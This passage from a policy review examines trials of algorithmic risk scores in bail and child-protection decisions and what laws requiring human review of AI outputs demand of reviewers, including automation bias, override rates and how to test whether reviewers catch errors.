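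The comparison with AI alone tested the formula's recommendation, which called for bail in about 36% of hearings. The commissioner working without a printout required it in about 25%. Some of the formula's extra false positives may come from the strict cutoff the county set rather than from poor predictions. A more lenient formula using the same scores might have done better.

As the commissioner grew familiar with the PSA, he felt better able to guess part of the scores in cases without a printout. If he guessed well, the two groups were more alike than the design intended, and the trial understates the printout's effect. The analysis also assumes that the printout could affect defendants' behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. He usually mentioned the printout when announcing his decision in front of the defendant, so the assumption fails if hearing about a score made defendants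 behave differently.

The commissioner called the PSA the best tool he had and believed it improved his decisions. He told a researcher he would be astonished if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or jail time. Agencies often rely on staff feedback to decide whether a tool works, and in this case the feedback was misleading.

### Are the scores too weak?

Danser and colleagues suspect that the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for the risk of missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores.

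That pattern is not conclusive. The framework also recommended closer supervision for some defendants, and the pretrial office followed those recommendations in the printout group. If supervision helped high-scoring defendants return to court, it would make an accurate score look like a weak predictor. The same would happen if judges kept the most worrying high-scoring defendants in jail.

Risk scores predict moderately well. A review of sentencing tools cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUC values between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. They also report that few studies check calibration, or whether predicted risks match observed rates, which matters to any judge who takes a predicted risk at face value.

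The algorithm in the New York simulation was more sophisticated than the PSA, which adds up points. It combined many decision trees, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They suggest it helps most with rich material such as text or images, while criminal risk tools usually work from a short list of facts.

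Another reason the PSA added little may be that the Dane County commissioner already had access to much of the same information. He said the PSA used most of the factors he already considered important. He could also look up criminal records on a computer during the hearing, though the staff who prepared the score had searched more databases than he could.

### Do judges override the wrong recommendations?

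*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines overrides by bail judges who already received an algorithm's recommendations. Because courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could compare each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved.

One study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Overriding a reasonably accurate algorithm at random usually replaces a correct answer with a mistake. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

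Angelova, Dobbie and Yang find suggestive evidence that the successful judges were more likely to use private information relevant to the defendant's behaviour, while the others were more likely to overreact to striking events. All of the judges could obtain information that the algorithm lacked, but most did not make better decisions as a result.

The finding that 90% of judges override badly is compatible with Rambachan's 20% because the two figures measure different things. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compare judges with an algorithm on a chosen outcome, while Rambachan counts only judges whose decisions no consistent threshold could explain. A judge can do worse than the algorithm on that outcome without making the kind of mistake that Rambachan's test detects.

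Poor overrides are therefore a good explanation for weak results in the courts that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied. The evidence from those courts also counts against weak scores as a general explanation, because the algorithm beat most judges when they disagreed with it. The evidence from Dane County is less clear. The printout did not make the commissioner measurably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. But his decisions led to less needless bail than the formula's recommendations would have. He may have been one of the judges who override well, or the formula may have been too strict.

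An average over all judges can hide the difference between those who override risk scores well and those who override them poorly. A court with nine poor overriders and one good one may see no overall benefit from the scores. To tell the judges apart, the court would need records of each judge's overrides and of what the defendants did next.

### Do judges want something else?

Judges sometimes override risk scores for reasons unrelated to prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores in felony sentencing. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

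Age was part of the reason. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raised a defendant's risk score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame, and they continued to give young defendants shorter sentences despite their high scores. A study that measured only reoffending would count these decisions as mistakes, which is an example of omitted payoff bias.

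Such a conflict limits what any score can achieve. If one of its best predictors is something that judges will not hold against a defendant, making the score more accurate may only produce more recommendations for them to reject. Better predictions cannot settle the conflict, but a legislature could by deciding whether youth should count for or against a defendant.

Judges' aims other than prediction explain less about bail, where the law gives them narrower questions to decide. Wisconsin law allows judges to set bail only as high as necessary to make the defendant return, so the commissioner looked first at the score for missed court dates. The main analysis in the 2025 paper counted new crimes instead. This might have hidden a benefit, but an earlier version of the paper also tested missed court dates and found no significant improvement in those either. In the New York simulation, the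 law gave judges the same goal as the algorithm, though they could still have cared about other things.

The decline in Virginia also shows why the length of a study matters. Judges may consult a score in its first months but later stop reading it, either because they learn that it conflicts with their aims or because the novelty wears off. In Dane County, staff in the courtroom made the printout harder to forget, but its effect was still modest. Statewide bail reforms are a different test because they can change the rules for using a score as well as the score itself.

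### What if the decision changes little?

Danser and colleagues suggest another explanation for why decisions changed and outcomes did not, which is that bail conditions may affect few defendants' behavior. Their best guess is that only about 5% of defendants in Dane County would miss court or commit a crime after a signed promise but not after, for example, a small cash bail. On that estimate, the other 95% would behave the same either way.

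Among defendants who scored 5 for risk of new crimes, the printout reduced the share released on a signed promise by 13 percentage points. If bail changes the behaviour of 5% of such people, the extra bail would prevent less than one crime per 100 defendants (13 × 0.05 = 0.65). An effect that small would be hard to detect even in a large trial.

This also helps explain why the New York simulation and the Dane County study had different results. The simulated algorithm chose who went to jail, and a person in jail cannot skip a court date. In Dane County, the commissioner decided who had to deposit money, and many of those people could pay, go home and still miss court.

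Even a score that identified exactly who would miss court would not solve this problem, because cash bail would still fail to bring most of them back. During the trial, Dane County began sending text-message reminders of court dates to everyone in its pretrial monitoring programme. Reminders are meant to reduce missed hearings without anyone having to predict who will miss one, but the trial was not designed to measure whether they worked.

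## Child protection teams that receive risk scores

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and cannot investigate them all. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county in which teams of social workers could consult a risk score when choosing which families to investigate. Children in the group with scores later had fewer hospital admissions for injuries, whereas the Dane County trial found no measurable improvement in outcomes. A visit from a social worker may change what happens to a child more than cash bail changes whether a defendant returns to court.

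### From the hotline to the decision

A teacher, doctor, police officer or relative calls the hotline, and a worker writes down the allegation. Most reports go to a team of about five social workers, including a supervisor, that meets the next weekday morning. One member reads the allegation aloud, others look up the family's earlier contact with the agency and any criminal record, and somebody types notes. The team talks until everyone agrees on whether to send an investigator. It sends one for about 30% of children. The other families may get an offer of voluntary help, but many never learn that anyone reported them.

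The team gets the score after the reading and before it chooses a response. The supervisor usually looks up a number from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the predicted chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. That chance is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The tool uses a form of logistic regression with several hundred possible inputs, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. Its AUC is 0.76. The tool does not use race. It also leaves out the current allegation, so a child with no history can get a low score even after a doctor reports a suspicious fracture.

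The workers could already look up nearly all the facts behind the score, but the tool combined them into one number. It gave no recommendation and no reasons for a particular score. Before the trial, trainers warned workers not to decide by the score alone, partly because the law would not allow it. The law required them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history, and barred them from investigating conduct that fell short of legal abuse or neglect, however high the score.

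The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Each household was randomly assigned, the first time it came before a team, to have its scores shown or hidden, and it stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports, and about 170 workers took part. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they recorded a score for at least 73% of the children who had one available.

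### Fewer injuries, no extra investigations

Teams investigated about the same share of children whether or not they saw the scores. But children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The p-value was 0.068, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the scores had no effect.

Grimon and Mills prefer a broader "harm index", which combines injuries with five other types of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as exposure to drugs and avoidable emergency visits. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them also show a fall, with p-values as high as 0.10. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to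 about 0.6%, but they had not preregistered this test. The results suggest a real benefit, but a second trial could easily find a smaller one.

Teams with scores prevented more harm with the same number of investigations, apparently because they chose better which families to investigate. The random draw made the two groups of children about equally endangered at the start. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with scores later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower. No investigator visited these children after that decision, so the difference suggests that teams with scores were better at recognising families they could leave alone. This result is significant only at the 10% level, but the families that were investigated provide separate evidence. Investigators, who normally did not know the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children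 they visited in the group with scores and 6% of those in the other group.

### Risk and benefit

The teams did not achieve this by visiting the children with the highest scores. The chance of an investigation was nearly the same at every score, with or without the tool.

A child protection agency should prioritize visits by how much they would reduce the risk to a child, rather than by how high the risk is. Suppose a team has time for one more investigation. One child has a 40% chance of serious harm, but an investigator visited last month, and another visit would only lower the chance to 38%. A second child has a 15% chance, and a visit would lower it to 5% because a violent new partner has just moved in and the agency can do something about it. Ranking by risk sends the investigator to the first child, where a visit would lower the chance of harm by 2 percentage points instead of 10.

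Grimon and Mills think the workers were making judgments of this kind. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the year before the report. But nobody measured how much a visit would have helped each child, so their view is an interpretation that fits the results.

They also suggest how the score helped. Piecing together a family's history takes effort, so a number that summarises it may leave the team more attention for the new allegation and for changes at home. The meeting notes offer some support for this. With scores available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). Almost all of the fall in harm was in harder cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

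These changes in wording are small, and the researchers chose the word lists themselves. Any number on the screen might have reminded workers to think about the family's past. For 11% of the children in the group with scores, workers tried to see a score but the system could not show one. Those children did no better than the group without scores, which suggests that the reminder to look was not enough, but the comparison was too weak to rule out a benefit.

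### When a team has already made up its mind

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) gives a less encouraging picture of such meetings. It draws on transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which covered 207 reports. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a similar score.

The researchers found only two cases where a score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider cuts that might have come from abuse or scratching. In the other, a child with a score of 20 already had an open case, and a worker alerted the colleagues handling it to a new allegation of sexual abuse. Otherwise, caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle of the range. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. When a score conflicted with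 their judgment, they explained it away, usually by arguing that the tool relied too much on history or lacked context.

Some of these objections were sound, because the tool did not take the current allegation into account. Others were wrong because caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use those records.

The contrast with Grimon and Mills may be partly due to when teams saw the score. Teams in Douglas County looked it up after reaching a first view, so they had a decision to defend. Teams in the other county saw it before they deliberated and could use it to decide what to discuss. This explanation is conjecture, because none of these studies compared the two timings. Counting changed decisions could also miss the kind of benefit that Grimon and Mills describe, because a team that sees the score early has no first decision to reverse. The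 transcripts come from the tool's early days and do not show what happened to the children.

Even when scores change decisions, the effect may not last. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical constraint, teams could see scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. They report that access to the scores modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some others to a less intrusive track, but did not increase investigations of high-risk families. The effects shrank over time even though teams consulted the tool more often. Workers may have learned from the scores or stopped taking them seriously, or the tool may have become less accurate.

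This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. After the tool arrived, teams investigated 48% of children in the morning and 37% in the afternoon, and the kinds of report also differed somewhat. A before-and-after comparison could remove such differences, but the earlier records do not reliably show which session handled a report. The paper nonetheless describes its method as a before-and-after comparison, then later says such a comparison is impossible. Vaithianathan also helped develop the tool used in the Colorado trial. The benefit in that trial was about the same for each of the first three quarters of children to enter, but there was none for the last quarter, perhaps because little time remained to observe hospital visits.

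### When the score is wrong

Workers who can explain away a correct score might also be able to recognise a wrong one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies this using a fault in the risk scoring system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, the county's hotline workers saw a score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to order an investigation. If the score for predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, the screen showed a flag and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. But database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of a family's actual data, so some workers saw the wrong score. The researchers later compared those scores with the correct ones.

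De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova extended the analysis in a later paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Workers investigated families whose flag was missing by mistake about as often as families with a correct flag. They would have investigated fewer of them if they had trusted the screen blindly. When workers investigated families whose scores were too low, the agency was also more likely to offer services or reopen an old case than for families with the same correct score.

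However, the fault did not affect families at random. Those with scores that were too low may have been more worrying in ways the correct score also missed, and most of the errors were small. Only 41 reports were wrongly flagged. Workers investigated them more often than similar reports without a flag, and those investigations led to services less often. This looks like automation bias, perhaps because workers had to go to a supervisor to override a flag, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

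Fogliato and colleagues suggest that workers caught errors because they had heard the call, could open the correct records, and in many cases had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately. If the last explanation is right, the county could catch fewer errors as experienced workers leave.

Workers in Allegheny County took the tool into account. After it arrived, they investigated 77% of the highest-risk reports, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. In the Colorado trial, which attached no rule about supervisors to the score, investigations did not shift towards high-scoring reports.

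### What the algorithm would have done alone

The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone for any group of Colorado families, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They sorted the children whose teams did not receive scores into four sets.

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
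|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the harm on record | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the harm on record | Use the harm on record |

The researchers did not know how large the benefit of a visit was, so they tried a wide range of values. They also allowed the algorithm to skip visits without penalty, which favoured it in the comparison. Even so, the teams with scores did slightly better than the algorithm at every value the researchers considered realistic, though the difference was within the margin of error.

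The trial is therefore stronger evidence that teams did better with the algorithm than without it, and weaker evidence that they did better than the algorithm alone. The true gap between the teams and the algorithm could be larger than the estimate, since some of the visits that the algorithm would have skipped probably protected a child. But if investigations sometimes do harm, skipping those would make children better off, and the assumption is less generous to the algorithm.

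A bigger limitation is that the designers built this algorithm to help people who had just heard the allegation, not to decide alone. A tool that decided alone would also need the allegation as an input, and it could try to predict the benefit of a visit instead of the chance of removal. The estimate provides very little evidence about how such a tool would perform.

An agency could also keep the team but require it to investigate when the score is high, unless it gives reasons for an override, as Haim and Vaithianathan suggest. They note that the scores in their county predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. But the teams may be judging whether a visit would help and whether the law allows one, rather than predicting removals.

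Grimon and Mills examined what a mandatory rule might add. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, the later harm index averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams lacked the tool, compared with 0.1 when they had it (p = 0.070 for the difference). A mandatory rule might have helped teams without scores, but teams that could see the scores seem to have already found most of the endangered children.

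### Race and income

In the Colorado group without scores, the harm index was higher for Black, Hispanic and low-income children than for others. With scores, the estimated gaps were 62% smaller for Black children, 82% smaller for Hispanic children and 55% smaller for children whose families received food benefits. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the p-value for Black children was 0.55. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result for such gaps, but Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after finding that the statistical software had calculated it incorrectly.

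The researchers also compared investigation rates by race. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than others, according to the regression table (the paper's text puts the gap at 60 points). With the tool, the gap nearly disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The test the researchers had registered in advance, which used the full range of scores instead of splitting them at the median, showed no significant change.

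The evidence that people moderate the algorithm's disparities is somewhat stronger. In Colorado, following the scores alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the unaided teams investigated. In Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues calculated that the tool alone would have sent investigators to 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports. Workers using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, respectively. That nine-point gap was the same as before the county introduced the tool, so workers kept the tool from widening the disparity, but the tool did not reduce it.

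### Do the records measure danger or surveillance?

Critics see these tools as part of a system that watches poor and minority families too closely. An agency that has watched some families more closely holds more reports about them, finds more to act on, and may remove more of their children. A model trained on those removals will then give similar families high scores. Hospital records could be biased in the same way if doctors are quicker to suspect abuse in some families than in others.

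Grimon and Mills respond that hospital records come from outside the agency and that the tool's developers never used them. Children with higher scores had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment across racial, ethnic and income groups. Most parts of the harm index also do not require a doctor to suspect abuse.

An investigation can send a child to hospital, for instance when an investigator finds an untreated condition, so the researchers left out the first 30 days after each child entered the trial. The results were similar when they included those days or left out the first 60. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, which suggests that the scores did not make families more reluctant to seek care, since that should have reduced visits of every kind.

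Past surveillance cannot easily explain why one group later had fewer injuries, because the random draw made it about equal in the two groups. This does not show that the scores are fair. Past surveillance could still inflate some families' scores and make them look more dangerous than they are, even if the scores help teams on average.

### Why the bail hearing may have turned out differently

The results of the two trials may be closer than they look. The Dane County trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the Colorado result was only just statistically significant. If the difference is real, several features of the settings could explain it, but neither trial was designed to test these explanations.

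| | Colorado child protection | Dane County bail |
|---|---|---|
| What the score leaves out | The entire current allegation | The police account and what the lawyers say, but not the charge |
| Time for a decision | About 20 minutes on average | Usually three to seven minutes |
| Who decides | A team of about five, unanimously | Mostly one commissioner, after hearing the lawyers |
| What the official can do | Send an investigator, offer services or involve the police | Accept a signed promise or require cash bail |

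In both places, the officials could already see most of the facts behind the score, so new facts are unlikely to explain the difference. Grimon and Mills think it helped that the tool used only the family's history, because the workers then knew exactly what they could add. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because no group received a score that took account of the allegation.

In Colorado, the benefit was concentrated in team discussions of at least 15 minutes, perhaps because longer meetings gave teams a better chance to use the score. But teams talk longest about hard cases, so this does not show that a longer bail hearing would help.

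There is a little more evidence on group discussion. Some disparities in harm fell further when larger teams used the tool, although the overall reduction in harm did not clearly depend on team size. The trial did not randomize team size or include individuals deciding alone. A colleague can question a poor reason for dismissing a score, but the Douglas County transcripts show that a whole team can also accept such a reason.

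Room to act has the best support of the four explanations. In Colorado, harm fell most in the groups of children where the teams most improved their choices of whom to investigate, which suggests that investigations protect children. In Dane County, by contrast, Danser and colleagues suspect that bail conditions changed few defendants' behaviour, in which case better bail decisions could prevent little harm.

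Eiermann and colleagues ask how caseworkers would respond to newer AI that reads the description of the alleged abuse and the family's circumstances. Caseworkers could no longer dismiss the AI's advice on the grounds that it had not seen the allegation, but they might still have better information about the caller's reliability, local services and the family.

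## What a duty of human review demands of the reviewer

The Colorado teams had about 20 minutes for an average case and could look up the family's history. Laws that require a person to review an AI system's output mostly let the agency decide how much time and information the reviewer gets, so a reviewer with three minutes per case may have the same legal duty as one with 20.

### What the laws require

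The most detailed duty is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including many that assist judges or help decide who gets public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest requirement because a person can know about the bias and still have it.

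Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in use by the 2027 date, unless the design changes significantly. A benefit office that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two years without meeting Article 14. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had been published by then, covering suppliers' quality management.

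An agency cannot escape the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), a system can be high-risk whether or not a person takes part in the decision, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Involving a person can therefore take a decision outside the rule, which gives agencies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. Regulators have tried to prevent this. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites European and British guidance under which a token gesture does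 not count as human involvement and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Article 22 can then apply even if a person at the lender formally makes the decision. The same reasoning might apply to a benefit office whose staff almost always follow a score, but the case concerned one company scoring people for another.

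The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can specify by regulation what that phrase covers. The Act also permits more automated decisions than before, as long as the people affected are told about the decision and can comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Stricter limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

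In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum does not bind state courts or county agencies, so it does not cover the tools in Dane County and Colorado.

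None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a share of the machine's errors that reviewers must catch.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, official guidance, and documents about American risk scores. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of those seven defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

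Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. American judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool would release, and more often when the defendant is Black. In several experiments, explanations meant to help people understand an algorithm's output made them trust wrong recommendations more. Reviewers also struggle to weigh each consideration independently. In simulated cases, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

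The task of reviewing may itself be part of the problem. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green points out that evaluating a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green's second argument is that a duty of review lends legitimacy to systems that agencies should not be using. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that the court's doubts still apply if it does.

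Human review also makes it easier to blame the wrong person. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives made a serious mistake, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them that system.

This concern about blame would hold even if reviewers were good at their job. If they caught most of a poor system's errors, the leaders who bought the system would find it easier to defend.

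### Do reviewers defer too much?

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily, in public decisions. Participants received a prediction along with warning signs from another source that it might be wrong. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, including one with 1,345 civil servants, participants followed the prediction no more often when they were told it came from an algorithm.

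This is evidence that people don't defer more to machines than to other people, but it doesn't show that they check advice well, because participants may have trusted both human and machine advice too much. A reviewer who accepts a bad score as readily as a colleague's bad report still lets the error through.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants showed this tendency whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. It could seriously skew a review process. Suppose a system wrongly flags 50 people from a minority and 50 from the majority for fraud, and a reviewer clears 20 of the minority and 40 of the majority. The reviewer has corrected 60% of the errors, but the minority's share of those still wrongly flagged has risen from half to three quarters.

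The civil servants did not show selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which discriminatory fraud controls harmed many families. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the publicity made officials more careful. If so, the tendency could return as memories of the scandal fade.

Newer studies also find no uniform tendency to defer to AI. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the AI too little weight. The Douglas County caseworkers habitually explained away scores they disagreed with. This resembles selective adherence, but nobody showed that a stereotype caused it.

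Some officials also override algorithms often, with good results. Green acknowledges that child protection workers in Allegheny County rejected many wrong scores, and the Dane County commissioner imposed less needless bail than the formula would have. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that only about 10% of bail judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it.

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong as a general rule. But the evidence supports Green's recommendation to assume that review is ineffective until an agency shows otherwise. A law can require human review without giving the reviewer the independent information that Allegheny County's hotline workers had.

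### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a benefits agency's system flags 30,000 cases a month, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to read each file and check the flag. That comes to 5,000 hours of work a month. If each reviewer has 140 hours a month for this work, the agency needs about 36 full-time reviewers. If it employs 12, they have less than three and a half minutes per case.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. If each check takes ten minutes, requiring two would double the staff needed. National or EU lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

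Reviewers also spend more hours per correction as the machine improves. If 5% of the 30,000 flags are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, they correct 900 errors a month, at about 5.6 hours of work each. If only 1% are wrong, the same staff correct 180, at nearly 28 hours each. An agency short of money may find 28 hours per correction hard to defend, even if each error costs somebody a month's rent.

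Overworked staff may also resent the task. In interviews for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025), six German officials said that heavy workloads made overseeing imperfect digital tools feel like an extra burden. Six interviews cannot show how common this is, but the staffing figures suggest why it happens.

An agency could send reviewers only the cases where they are likely to help, and give them more time for each. The remaining decisions would then be solely automated, and for those with significant effects, the agency would need to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. A rule meant to protect people from unchecked automated decisions can therefore lead an agency to review every case briefly, when reviewing some of them carefully might correct more errors.

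### What a low override rate means

Some of the guidance that Green reviewed says regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But the right number of overrides depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. Suppose it is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who checks every file carefully and overrides only the 20 wrong cases would have the same override rate as one who overrides 20 cases at random to appear diligent.

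| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (most likely result) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors corrected | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 4 of 980 | 20 of 980 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors remaining | 8 | 40 |

Both reviewers agree with the machine 98% of the time. A third reviewer who approved everything unread would leave 20 errors, fewer than the random reviewer. If a regulator required reviewers to override 10% of decisions, at least 80 of the 100 overrides would be wrong, because the machine made only 20 errors.

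A low override rate shows that review is failing only if there is also evidence that the system makes many more errors than reviewers reject. If an audit finds that 10% of a system's answers are wrong and reviewers override 1% of all answers, they miss at least nine out of ten errors.

### Testing the reviewers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that the screen has an override button and that staff have attended a course on automation bias. To learn whether reviewers notice errors, an evaluator has to put known errors in the cases they review.

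Airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. A benefits agency could likewise add files in which it knows the machine's answer is wrong, and count how many the reviewers reject. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, such as a decision based on last year's income, because reviewers who catch crude mistakes may still miss realistic ones. The agency also needs to include files in which the machine's answer is known to be right, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It has to remove the test files before they affect a real claimant.

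With 100 planted errors a month among 30,000 cases, reviewers would rarely see one. If they caught 60, the office's true detection rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. But each of the 36 reviewers would see only about three planted errors a month, so the agency would need a year or more to judge an individual reviewer.

An agency can measure how much the machine's answer influences reviewers by having a second official decide a sample of the same cases without seeing that answer. Suppose these officials disagree with the machine in 12% of cases, while reviewers who see its answer override it in 2%. The answer is clearly affecting the reviewers, but it may be preventing mistakes they would have made alone. A senior panel could check by deciding the disputed cases without knowing which answer came from the machine. A monthly sample of 600 cases would take the second officials about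 100 hours, less than one full-time post, plus the panel's time.

An agency could also ask every reviewer to record a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved the final result. It may also carry a risk, because teams in the Douglas County meetings that had already reached a view tended to defend it. The best order may differ between offices, and an agency can test both.

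### When disagreeing takes more work

A reviewer who notices an error still has to decide whether correcting it is worth the trouble. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies Avola, a program that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use when deciding who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies written law through coded rules that legal experts check. In its public register of algorithms, the city tells residents that Avola decides nothing automatically and that the caseworker has the final say.

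A legal adviser from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers use that power. Caseworkers might be short of time, and those who depart from Avola's recommendation might have to write a report for quality assurance staff, who check whether the departure was justified. Accepting the recommendation would take less effort and attract less attention.

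That incentive could be strong. If accepting a recommendation takes ten minutes and rejecting it takes 30, including the report, each rejection puts the caseworker two cases behind. A caseworker who has good reason to reject 50 recommendations a month would need almost 17 extra hours to do so. Some of the claimants in those 50 cases would probably get the wrong decision because the caseworker ran out of time.

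De Troya and colleagues did not measure whether this happens. None of their eight participants was a caseworker, and the paper does not compare how often caseworkers departed from Avola's results with and without a report. They describe a hypothetical case in which Avola rejects an eligible person because of out-of-date records, and the caseworker accepts the result because a program that "implements the law" seems unlikely to be wrong. That decision would be unlawful even if the rules were coded accurately.

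Requiring reasons can also improve an office's decisions if most of its overrides are mistakes and having to write a report discourages the weakest ones. Green includes written justification and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers should evaluate. The requirement's value depends on whether it deters more bad overrides than good ones, which planted errors could help reveal. An agency could also reduce the imbalance by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine.

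### Justifying the system before using it

Green proposes instead that an agency write a report, before it uses an algorithm, justifying why the algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the technology became, including, in Green's view, police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that it does not displace discretion that the decision needs.

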